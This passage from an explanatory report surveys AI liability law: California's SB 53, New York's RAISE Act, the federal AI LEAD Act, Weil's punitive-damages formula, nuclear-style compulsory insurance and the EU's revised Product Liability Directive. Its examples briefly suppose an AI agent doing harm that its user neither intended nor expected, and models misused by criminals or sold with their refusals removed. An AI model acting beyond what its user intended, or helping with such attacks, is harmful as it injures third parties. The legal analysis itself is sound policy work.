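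A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the requirements to publish information and dropped the duty of care. New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed had penalties of up to $30 million, according to the newsletter Material Tech. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

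| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
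| Largest penalty | A percentage of the computing cost of training | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, up to June 2026, the most demanding state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an injured person sue for a violation. Both could still affect private suits, because if a developer ignores its published safety plan, claimants can use the plan as a standard for judging its conduct. A vague plan is much less useful to them, so the companies' lawyers have a reason to keep the promises general.

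### AI systems as products

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines an AI system as a "covered product". That definition would settle in federal law whether a chatbot is a product, which is still an open question in the ChatGPT cases.

Under the proposed rules, a developer could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a product so defective that it was unreasonably dangerous. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court, usually within four years. The firm adds that a business using someone else's model could be liable if it misused the model or modified it without permission, but could ask to leave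 the case if the developer was available and able to pay. This last rule favours victims because it keeps a defendant in the case who can compensate them.

The Act defines a claimant as any person who brings a liability action, so the stroke patient might qualify despite never having used the model. The patient would no longer have to persuade a judge that a model is a product. The patient would still have to prove that the developer's failure caused the brain damage, and the developer's best defence would still be the gang's crime.

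The child-safety group Fairplay and the Transparency Coalition support the bill. The coalition compares AI to car brakes and aspirin, which product law already covers. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Barnes & Thornburg objects that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury, so companies could be liable under rules that did not exist when they released a model. Congress could easily fix that by covering only models released after the bill became law.

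Lyons (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, rejects any special liability rules for AI. Writing about state laws shortly before the senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, he argued that harsher rules for AI would discourage people from using it and favour large companies over start-ups and nonprofits. This objection applies less well to the Act than to most rival proposals, because the Act mainly extends to AI the kind of liability that other manufacturers already face. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

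### Paying for disasters that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks ordinary damages cannot deter the worst AI disasters, because the developer could not pay them and, if the disaster were bad enough, no court would be able to award them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes making developers pay earlier, when smaller accidents reveal the same danger.

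Weil would add punitive damages when a model causes an accident related to a possible disaster that its developer could never pay for. Suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, for an expected cost of $10 million. Releasing it also creates a one-in-ten chance of a related accident costing $5 million, which the developer can pay for. To make the developer bear the disaster's whole expected cost, the court would divide $10 million by the one-in-ten chance of collecting it, and award $100 million on top of the $5 million. In general, if the disaster has probability *q* and cost *H*, and the smaller accident has probability *p*, the extra award is *qH*/*p*.

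Weil combines this with strict liability, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and he argues that training and releasing some advanced models belongs in the same category. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

The proposal faces serious constitutional obstacles. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is 20 times the compensation. In 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil has a possible answer, because the Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that could have happened, but that comparison involved a conventional fraud, not a one-in-a-million disaster. Nobody can estimate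 such a probability reliably, and a tenfold error would change the award in the example from $100 million to $1 billion. Punitive damages also normally require malice or something close to it, so a legislature would probably have to change the law first.

Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, took up the strict-liability part of this approach but did not become law. It would have made developers liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, and that the model's user neither intended nor could reasonably have expected. It fits the case of the health official's agent much better than that of the extortion gang, which intended the attack. Some liability proposals also let a court treat an AI as if it had the state of mind a claim requires. AI Frontiers says this would make it significantly easier for claimants to win, because intent is hard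 to prove even when everyone involved is human.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Strict liability doesn't compensate anyone if the developer is bankrupt, so several proposals borrow from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operator of each large American reactor to carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all these reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available in total. In a serious accident, the operators give up many of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

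In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed that frontier AI developers have limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic events, and that they be required to insure against it. Because the liability would be exclusive, victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses using its models.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits. About 95 reactors share the cost of a nuclear accident, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so each would have to contribute far more. A reactor accident also happens at a known place, and investigators can measure the radiation. The victims of a cyberattack might not know which model the attackers used, or whether they used one. Tracing the attack is even harder if the model is open-weight, because its developer has no logs. A cap would also leave the public to pay for the largest disasters, though the public already pays when a developer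 goes bankrupt.

Insurers have become more cautious about covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. WR Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, far less than the billions at stake in some claims.

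Insurers worry that a single fault in a widely used model could injure thousands of policyholders' customers at once, more than they worry about one large loss, which they can usually absorb. If they refuse to cover that risk, compulsory insurance would either amount to a ban on releasing the model or require the government to provide the cover. A legislature could start with a low minimum level of cover and raise it as insurers gained experience, but at first this would do little about catastrophes.

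### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union has gone further than Congress in applying product law to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which each member state must write into its own law, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. A person who suffers injury, psychological harm or damage to private property must prove that a defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness.

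The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company stays responsible for defects that appear after the sale while it still controls the product, for example through updates. This rule suits hosted models, which developers change often.

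Under the directive, a criminal's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm. A European stroke patient would therefore have a much better answer to the argument that the gang broke the chain of causation. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, and it is unclear how much resistance to criminals the public is entitled to expect from a general-purpose model. According to the directive's introduction, information such as the content of an e-book is not a product. A developer could use that to defend a model's advice, much as the publisher of the mushroom guide defended its book, though the argument is weaker for a model that writes a working attack program.

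Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the resulting defects. A university that publishes a small model for research would probably qualify for the exemption. A large company that gives away its weights to attract customers to its paid services might not. If a licence restricts how people use the weights, it is doubtful that the model counts as open-source. Somebody who substantially modifies a model and supplies it to others can become liable as its manufacturer. That would cover a business that sells a version with its refusals removed, but it would not help a victim who cannot find the seller.

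The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europeans who want to sue a developer for failing to act on a flagged account, rather than for a defect in the model, must therefore still rely on national negligence law, which varies by country.
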